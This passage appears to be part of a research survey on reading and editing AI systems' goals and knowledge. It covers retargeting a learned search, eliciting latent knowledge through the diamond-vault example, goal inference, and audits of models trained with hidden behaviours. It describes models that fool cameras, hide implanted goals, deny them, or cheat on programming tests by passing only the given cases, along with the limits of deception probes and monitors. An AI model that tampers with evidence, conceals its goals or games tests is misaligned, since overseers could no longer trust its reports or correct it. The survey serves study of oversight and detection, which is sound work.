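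Even a search with a separate target slot may accept only a few kinds of target. In the corridor the slot holds a room number, and the maze network's channels hold a location. Neither can hold "what the user intends", even if the world model represents it. A chess engine's search maximises a score, so to retarget it an engineer would have to write a function that scores every position.

One commenter on the proposal suggests avoiding part of this difficulty by using a type of model-based agent in which programmers write the search and training supplies only the world model. Engineers would then know where the search is, and could assign high or low values directly to concepts in the model. They would still have to decide which concepts to value and how to handle edge cases, which could arise when the agent learns something new or considers an innovative plan that would create unfamiliar conditions.

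Wentworth expects the wanted concept to exist because of his *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the world has compact summaries, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. If this is true, engineers can expect to recognise many of a system's concepts, though they may still choose the wrong one.

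Suppose a delivery robot's world model contains one state that tracks whether the parcel is in the lab and another that tracks whether the lab's scanner has registered it. The two always agree on ordinary deliveries, so a probe trained on those deliveries could find either. If engineers mistake the scanner state for the parcel state and aim the search at it, the robot may peel off the label and carry only that to the scanner. A misidentified concept is more dangerous as a search target than when it is only read, because the search looks for whatever plan satisfies the target most easily, and under that plan the two states may no longer agree.

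### What might restore the old target

If training continues with the old reward after the edit, the new behaviour will get less reward than the old one, so training will adjust the weights to restore the old behaviour. Engineers can stop training or keep repeating the edit. If they keep repeating it, training might also shift control to parts of the network that don't depend on the edited target.

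Even without further training, other parts of a system may override the search, as Leela's later layers do when they replace the right move with a safer one. An edited network could likewise find a plan for its new target but then act on an old preference. People would pose the same problem because, as Wentworth observes, they mostly act out of cache. Changing what a person searches for would have little immediate effect on habits that don't involve searching.

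### Schemes that can use weaker tools

Shah's other reason for preferring more complicated alignment schemes was that they can use partial interpretability. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Even if the debaters can make credible claims only about which neurons are active, one of them could point out that the other is thinking about something dangerous. Retargeting gains nothing from this kind of evidence, because it requires engineers to locate both the search and the concept. Wentworth agreed that this point and the existence of a retargetable search are the cruxes.

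Another commenter suggested a weaker version of the proposal. If engineers could detect a search and read its target, they could restart training with different settings whenever the target was wrong. This would avoid editing the search, but engineers would still need to read the target reliably.

Wentworth also argues that a failure of his assumptions might not be so bad, because it would probably undermine many of the other schemes too and because a system without a retargetable search might not be dangerous. The second reason is doubtful. The corridor robot with the stored table is as good at reaching room 10 as the retargetable robot, and it is harder to correct. A system could be dangerous in the same way if it pursued one bad goal with heuristics made for that goal. Generality makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a system could use a shared search for its subgoals while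 the rules for choosing them were scattered through its weights.

### Which claim retargeting needs

Retargeting needs a strong form of the planning claim, in which the planner also takes its overall target from a place that engineers can change separately. The correlation claim is enough only for finding a candidate concept with a probe. If the structure claim holds, engineers can redirect a system by editing what it represents, as with the map robot, but they can't expect it to find new ways to reach an unfamiliar target.

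The proposal requires only that writing a certain state in a certain place makes the system choose actions that lead to a certain kind of outcome. The search doesn't have to "want" its target, and the target state doesn't have to refer to anything, so the proposal is compatible with a deflationary reading of content. A particular edit to the maze network's channel has the same effect whether we say the channel holds a goal or a belief, but the two descriptions lead engineers to expect different results from edits they haven't tried. The proposal would fail under the stronger deflationary reading, which also covers internal structure.

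On the deflationary view of content, choosing the right concept means working out which outcomes the system would bring about if engineers made a given state its target, including outcomes that never occurred in training. To distinguish a state that tracks the parcel from one that tracks the scanner, they could put a parcel in the lab with the scanner switched off and see which state changes. But they can test only for differences they have thought of, and a capable search may find others.

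## Eliciting latent knowledge

Overseers who can't set a system's target might still check each of its plans before it acts. To do this, they need to know what each plan would lead to, and the system may have information about this that they lack. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to give overseers that information.

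### The diamond in the vault

In their example, a vault contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping burglars. An AI system operates the devices in ways too complicated for people to follow. The system includes a trained *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A search program goes through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

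Some sequences leave the vault empty but produce a video that appears to show the diamond, for example because a robber puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Suppose the search considers a million sequences, of which 10 keep the diamond safe and 100 replace it with a convincing picture. People would rate all 110 videos equally, so a search that chose among those sequences at random would pick one with a picture 91 per cent of the time. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable search might find a way to fool every camera.

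The predictor could hardly predict what a covered camera will show without taking the cover into account, so "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

### Two reporters that fit the same data

People can label only situations they understand, so the obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce, since both answer the easy cases correctly. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for what is in the room and translates them into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe.

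| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber covers the camera with a picture and takes it | No | Yes |

The training data contains cases like the first two. Both reporters match every label on these cases, so they have the same loss. If someone adds the third case and labels it from the video, the label will be "yes", and the simulator will have the lower loss.

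Better labels help only up to a point. A person who operates the devices and tampers with the camera can label the result correctly even if an observer would be fooled. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that simulates a hasty observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick people know. That reporter would still miss tampering based on a transistor effect in the camera that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but training might find useful regularities faster than people could learn them.

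Engineers could also penalise complicated reporters. A simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only the concepts in the question. But as the predictor grows, the translator may become more complex while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computation more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but they also describe cases in which simulating a person takes less computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

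These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a plausible predictor for which it would fail, so their counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

### What the predictor has to know

The problem assumes that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. If this means only that the answer can be computed from its internal state, the predictor would count as knowing almost everything. Even if its activations only preserved the earlier video and the planned actions, a powerful enough decoder could work out from them where the diamond will be. The correlation claim is therefore too weak for this problem.

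Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a predictor knows a fact, but they don't define knowledge. The fact should have observable effects and matter for the predictor's accuracy. Some feature of the predictor's computation should correlate robustly with the fact, and this correlation should help explain why the predictor does well.

The last sign requires the structure claim, at least for the part of the world the question is about. Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether a picture covers the camera. If an engineer changes the diamond variable from "gone" to "present" while the camera is uncovered, the predicted video should change at once. If a picture covers the camera but will tear an hour later, the same edit should change the predicted video only from the tear onwards. The two variables would then combine as the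 diamond and the picture do in the vault.

If the picture never tears, the video is the same whether or not the diamond is there. A predictor could then stop tracking the diamond once the picture was up without losing accuracy, and it would contain no knowledge of the theft for a reporter to translate. But it would still need to represent the picture, so overseers should ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room. Christiano and colleagues think a truthful answer to that question would be enough to avoid plans that involve tampering.

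### What planning adds

The vault system as a whole plans, because its search program compares the predicted results of possible actions, but the predictor itself doesn't need to plan. If a human guard chose a sequence of actions and then asked the predictor whether the diamond would be safe, the choice between translator and simulator would be the same. The problem of eliciting knowledge therefore doesn't depend on the planning claim.

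Planning makes a bad reporter more dangerous, as it does a misidentified target. If a reporter wrongly approves one sequence in 10,000, a guard who picked sequences without regard to its answers would rarely encounter the error, but a search for approved sequences would encounter it much more often. Christiano and colleagues assume a simple search written by programmers. If the search were learned, overseers would also have to elicit the knowledge in its learned parts.

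### Looking for truth without labels

Since human labels favour the simulator when people are wrong, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Their method, contrast-consistent search, trains a linear probe to assign the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

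[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy.

The probe was right on 71.2 per cent of questions, averaged over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. Putting a series of wrong answers before each question lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

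*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property h of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe that outputs h for the first statement and 1 − h for the second has a loss of zero. In practice, the method's result therefore depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

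They confirmed this with film reviews and the language model Chinchilla. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another test, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which is what a human simulator would do.

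### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose knowledge and answers differ in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when "Bob" appears. In addition problems, for instance, the error is to make the first digit of the sum one too high, so with "Bob" in the prompt the model accepts 12 + 34 = 56.

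The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer even when Bob's name was present. In later layers, they sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead.

A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random true example above a random false one, so chance was 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in training. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's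 easy questions but only 15 per cent when trained on all the data, even though its supposed advantage was learning from unlabelled questions.

This is good evidence that a model can keep a usable record of the right answer while it writes a wrong one, but weaker evidence that probes would avoid the human simulator. Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" would do as well as a probe for truth. A probe for what a well-informed person would believe would also do as well, because the researchers needed questions whose answers people already know. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't practically test questions that human experts can't answer, since they would have nothing to check the probe against.

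### Secrets and deception

More recent experiments examine models that withhold information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both with methods that use only the model's outputs and with methods that read its activations. They describe the result as a proof of concept. Since the output-only methods worked, recovering this secret didn't require access to the model's internals.

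*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains truthfulness probes on censored Chinese language models, which nobody built for such an experiment. To check the method, the paper first reproduces an earlier probe for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7 per cent of deceptive ones in a role-playing test. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 87 correct alarms and 999 false ones in every 100,000 responses.

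Detecting deception is also a different task from finding out what the vault's predictor knows about the room. Overseers can learn from a deception probe that they shouldn't trust an answer and still not know the right one. The predictor may not be deceiving anybody, because it correctly predicts the video and nobody trained it to describe the room.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona inside the model, which has direct access to the model's internal states and is trained to report what the model knows. But if trainers can reward only reports they can check, a persona that tells them what they would believe anyway earns as much reward as an honest one.

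### Criteria for belief

An overseer who has found a candidate state needs some way to decide whether to treat it as the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state gives the right answer on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
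- *Coherence*: the state gives consistent answers when someone rephrases, negates or combines statements.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

To test whether the model uses its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", researchers could change that state from true to false and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using that state.

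Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy and coherence are not enough. In earlier work they examined probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on simple facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Contrast-consistent search relies on coherence, but many properties other than truth are also coherent. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities can change when the statements are negated.

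Someone with a deflationary view of content can accept all four criteria, because the criteria concern only what researchers can read from the states and what happens when researchers change those states. Herrmann and Levinstein justify the criteria partly by saying they are useful to the people interpreting the model, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. Only the stronger deflationary reading, which also covers internal structure, would conflict with the criterion of use.

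The human simulator is harder to rule out with these criteria. A state that records what well-informed people believe would be accurate on every question whose answer researchers know, and as coherent and uniform as those people are. A language model would also use it constantly, because it helps predict what people write.

In the vault example, researchers could still distinguish the predictor's representation of the diamond from its representation of the guard's belief by testing how the predictor uses each one. If an engineer changes the representation of the guard's belief, the predictor should predict different behaviour from the guard but still predict an empty pedestal behind the torn picture. If she changes the representation of the diamond, the prediction for the pedestal should change. The test is harder to apply to a language model, because nearly all its outputs depend on what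 people think. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that without knowing a model's overall algorithm, researchers often can't say how a change in belief should affect its output.

### Concepts that don't match

So far the translator has had something definite to translate. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The translator can find the points where the diamond is and check which description covers them. But the predictor might use regularities that people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy models that are neither more nor less detailed versions of human ones. They admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist.

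In one example from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while an AI system predicts flu from viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party and the people ask whether there was miasma, the researchers would like the system to say yes, because something real produced the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say no. But if the guests caught the virus by shaking hands outdoors, the human concept doesn't settle whether that counts as miasma. Two translators could therefore agree on every clear case and disagree on this one without either being wrong.

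Christiano and colleagues respond by restricting the problem to *narrow* elicitation, in which only an unambiguously wrong answer counts as a failure. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair. But the claim that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it is clearly false. The reporter therefore has to distinguish the ordinary causal history from alternatives that would look the same, which it can do even if the predictor has no concept of a chair.

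The restriction to clear cases suits a deflationary reader, because people decide which differences matter and the predictor's states only have to differ accordingly. Christiano and colleagues also think this restriction may be enough for safety. They argue that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. That helps only if overseers learn that the case is ambiguous. A reporter trained to say yes or no in clear cases might also say yes in unclear ones, and a search for approved plans could then select plans that lead to unclear cases.

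The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way to avoid translation. Overseers would collect cases in which they trust that the diamond is safe, and find an explanation of how the predictor's computation leads it to predict that the diamond will appear on camera. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation applied. In one proposed test, a small moving pattern crosses a simulated grid and sets off two sensors, the second 200 steps after the first. The method should raise an alarm if two separate patterns happen to set off the sensors at the same interval, even though the readings are identical.

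Mallen and colleagues tried a simple statistical version, which distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95 on the same scale as before. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* later tested many kinds of detector and found that they could discriminate well on some tasks. The full proposal still lacks an adequate definition of an explanation. An alarm would also show only that the diamond appears on camera for an unfamiliar reason, so overseers might have to reject plans that protect it in a new way.

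## Reading an agent's goals from its internals

If overseers knew an agent's goal, they could object to a bad one before the agent made any plans. They could infer the goal from the agent's behavior, or look inside the agent for a state that represents it.

### One policy, two goals

Inverse reinforcement learning needs both a policy and a model of the environment to infer a goal, usually a reward function. An observer who has only the policy has to guess the model, and different guesses can lead to different inferred goals.

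Suppose a robot moves between a lobby and a lab by pressing a red or a green button, and it presses red at every step. On one model of the buttons, red leads to the lobby with probability 0.9 and to the lab otherwise, while green does the reverse. On a second model, the colours are swapped. If the robot earns one point for each step that ends in the room it wants, always pressing red earns the following average per step:

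| | Robot wants the lobby | Robot wants the lab |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No policy can earn more than 0.9, so the same behaviour is optimal for reaching the lobby under the first model and for reaching the lab under the second. An observer can learn which model is true by watching where the robot ends up, but inferring the robot's goal requires knowing which model it acts on. If red really leads to the lobby, the robot may want to be there, or it may want the lab and be wrong about the buttons.

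Knowing the environment and the policy perfectly doesn't settle the matter, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer looks for a pair that produces the observed policy π:

p(R) = π.

Every reward function passes this test, because the planner might ignore the reward and press red regardless. That explanation seems contrived, and the usual way to exclude contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. A short program can turn the policy into any of these three explanations, so each is about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be:

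- The agent follows the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- The agent takes whichever action pays most immediately, and the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does.
- The agent takes whichever action pays least immediately, and the reward is −1 for doing what the policy does.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The robot may want the lobby and choose well, or it may want to avoid the lobby and choose as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people would accept are more complicated than the three above, because those explanations must describe people's biases in detail. Observing the agent in more environments may not resolve the ambiguity, although it can if the agent is known to act optimally. They conclude that people who infer each other's preferences must share assumptions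 about what counts as rational.

Engineers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by inspecting the planner. They could find out whether the robot compares two numbers before it presses a button or always presses the red one. If it presses the button with the lower number, they can call the numbers costs and say that it wants the lobby, or call them rewards and say that it chooses badly. The choice of words doesn't change what the robot does, and to write in new numbers, the engineers only need to know that it picks the lower one.

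### How much a goal helps to predict

Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour suggests a way to measure how goal-directed the system is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on a goal with random guesses. For a single decision with n options, their score is

max over β of E[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)],

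where the average is over the situations s that the agent meets and the decisions d that it makes. The predicted probability π_β(d|s) is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the expected utility of the decision. The number β expresses how reliably an agent with this goal would choose the better option, and MacDermott and colleagues use whichever value predicts best.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese also gives 80 per cent, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2, or 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away would also score 0.69, because pursuing an outcome and avoiding it are scored the same way. MacDermott and colleagues note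 that giving negative scores to agents that do worse than chance would fix this.

The score measures evidence for a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a grid world with a cliff, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because the goal became easier to reach by accident.

The result also depends on which variables the investigator considers. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. An agent can score close to zero if the investigator leaves out the variable it is pursuing. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. The three delivery robots make the same moves on their daily round, so they all get the same score there, although only one of them plans.

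### Predicting decisions in new conditions

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that the observer knows the agent's goal. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its usual environment and chooses what it believes is best.

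Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make patients healthy. Some patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree about the usual patients but disagree about those who take the drug. Their equations give the following chances of recovery:

| | Usual patients, both models | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
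|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system chooses B for its usual patients with either model. For patients on the second drug, it chooses B with the first model and A with the second model. The models can differ because the data don't show how patients with a different blood pressure would have responded if a drug had changed it.

Observers can sometimes rule out a decision the agent might make in new conditions, especially if those conditions were common in the earlier data. But Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone never rules out any decision if observers know only that something about a variable has changed, but not how. The same is true if the agent pursues a proxy for the known goal and observers assume nothing about how the two are related. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions,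 so these results support testing it in more varied ways as well as examining its internals.

Attributing a goal to behaviour doesn't require any of the three claims about a world model, because the observer supplies a model and checks whether the behaviour fits. Bellot and colleagues say that their causal model represents the agent's decisions without describing its architecture. The attribution can therefore hold even if the stronger deflationary reading is right and the agent contains no matching structure. However, two attributions that fit all past behaviour equally well can give different predictions for a new case.

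### Objectives inside the system

Proposals to read a goal from a network's internals usually start from a 2019 paper on learned optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They counted a system as an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. If training produces such a system, the objective is somewhere in the network, and researchers could in principle find it even while the system behaves well for other reasons.

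This premise assumes more than competence and planning. One of the two corridor robots plans and has a target slot, but its stored table also favours room 10, so no single part of the robot contains the whole objective.

Finding an agent's objective may not be enough to understand it. In 2020 John Wentworth described one reason, which he called the *pointers problem*. He argued that people's values are functions of variables in their own world models. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about something they infer but never observe. Such variables may correspond to nothing outside the model, as with miasma, the bad air once thought to cause disease.

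Suppose a robot's goal is for the office–lab door to be open, and builders remove the wall between the two rooms. The building no longer has an office–lab door, open or shut. Overseers who have found the goal in the robot's memory can work out when it would record success, and so predict what it will do. But the state of the building doesn't determine whether the robot got what it wanted, and on Egan's view there need be no further fact about this. The gap is more serious for people who want an AI system to act on their values, because the system must decide what would count as satisfying a value whose object doesn't exist.

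*Finding Goals in the World Model* is a 2022 proposal for solving part of this problem with an AI system's world model. Researchers would infer the goal of a human operator represented in that model, not the system's own goal. The proposal assumes a design like EfficientZero, in which programmers write the search and the world model is learned in training. Researchers would find the operator in the world model, work out which policy the model attributes to the operator, infer a utility function from that policy, and give that function to the search.

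The inference favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. In outline, it weights each utility function U in proportion to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the operator),

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that describes U. Suppose one policy in ten does as well as the operator on one goal, and one in a thousand does as well on another equally simple goal. The second goal then gets 100 times as much weight. This removes the opposite explanations that trouble Armstrong and Mindermann, because almost any policy does better than someone who is failing as badly as possible. It does so by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is the kind of assumption they say an observer needs.

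That assumption may be wrong. According to the proposal itself, people might be poor at satisfying the goals they would endorse, and the method would then return some other goal that they happen to satisfy better. Also according to the proposal, nobody knows, even in principle, how to find the "programs" that a neural world model is simulating. A search for agents might find chess programs, evolution or thermostats instead of the operator. And if the world model's concepts differ greatly from human ones, the preference for simplicity could lead to strange utility functions. The method requires the structure claim to hold for the part of the world model that represents the operator, since researchers would have to replace the operator's policy and see what the model then predicts.

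### A goal square in a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goal information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The model received the full grid as text and had to reach a goal square on it.

A small neural network used as a probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares from the model's activations. Its accuracy was highest on 11 × 11 grids, at 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural probe usually found the goal but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even on 15 × 15 grids. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned about its next move.

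Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map they had decoded. On average, 58 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right on that map. They suggest that many errors come from an imprecise map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a wrong map also makes some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the true grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one.

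Interventions gave weaker results. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it output its move. Replacing the activations in every layer where the model processes the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so that result doesn't locate a goal inside the model. The experiment supports the correlation claim for the goal's position, but not yet the structure claim.

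The position of the goal square is also different from the objective of reaching it, which came from the prompt. The model's behaviour suggested another objective. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could describe this as a weak desire for keys or as a habit, but the experiment doesn't show which description fits the mechanism.

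### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers can test methods for finding goals more directly by training a model to behave in a known way and asking an auditor to identify the behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are habits, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

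The auditor was an AI agent that could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 per cent and used none of the audited model's internals. It had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hurt with others. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. In one case favourable to the tools, the auditor found a model's secret bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat and in 14 of 16 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe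 another model's activations in words. The auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs by writing varied openings for the model's replies.

The auditor was part of the problem. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The internal tools pointed to programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the information was missing from the activations.

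*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) separated the tools' contribution from what models reveal about themselves. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten input fields, such as whether logging was switched off. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave a false rule, and some had no training in explaining themselves. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

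When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods that estimate how much each input affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mainly detected which fields and values were in the input, not which of them decided the answer. The rules were not goals, but anyone looking for a goal faces the same difficulty, because a network can represent many outcomes without pursuing all of them.

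How often an audit finds an implanted behaviour also depends on how researchers implanted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models that showed the same behaviour, such as a preference for Italian food, about equally often. An auditor using activation oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of cases when researchers had trained it in directly, but in 16.3 per cent when the model had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of the unnatural texts it uses. If so, some successful audits detect those traces and would do worse on a goal that developed during ordinary training.

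The strongest results also came from comparing the model's activations with those of a version without the behaviour. Overseers of a new system may have no such version. If the goal developed gradually, they wouldn't know which earlier version to use.

### What makes a readable state a goal

An auditor who wants only a warning can rely on the correlation claim. A pattern of activations that reliably accompanies a bias against regulation is useful whether or not it causes the bias. But the warning may fail on a model that acquired the same bias in another way.

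Calling a state the system's goal requires the structure claim, because changing the state should change which outcome the system brings about. The test should use situations in which the old and new goals require different actions. If a delivery robot's supposed goal is to have parcels in the lab, engineers could change the destination in that goal to the store, then check that the robot goes to the store and still knows where the lab is. Without the second check, they could mistake a changed belief about the building for a changed goal.

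Overseers who want to predict the system's behavior in unfamiliar situations usually need the planning claim as well. They can't tell from the map robot's destination alone that it will drive up to the second shut door, because that depends on its fixed rule. For the search robot, they can predict the route from the destination and the floor plan, even for combinations of shut doors that nobody has tested.

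Even then, the state you read has to be the one that controls the choice. In the corridor robot with the stored table, the slot and the table agreed before the engineer's edit, so reading the slot gave the right answer. The robot's behaviour didn't show that the table mattered. After the edit, anyone who reads the slot will usually predict the wrong room.
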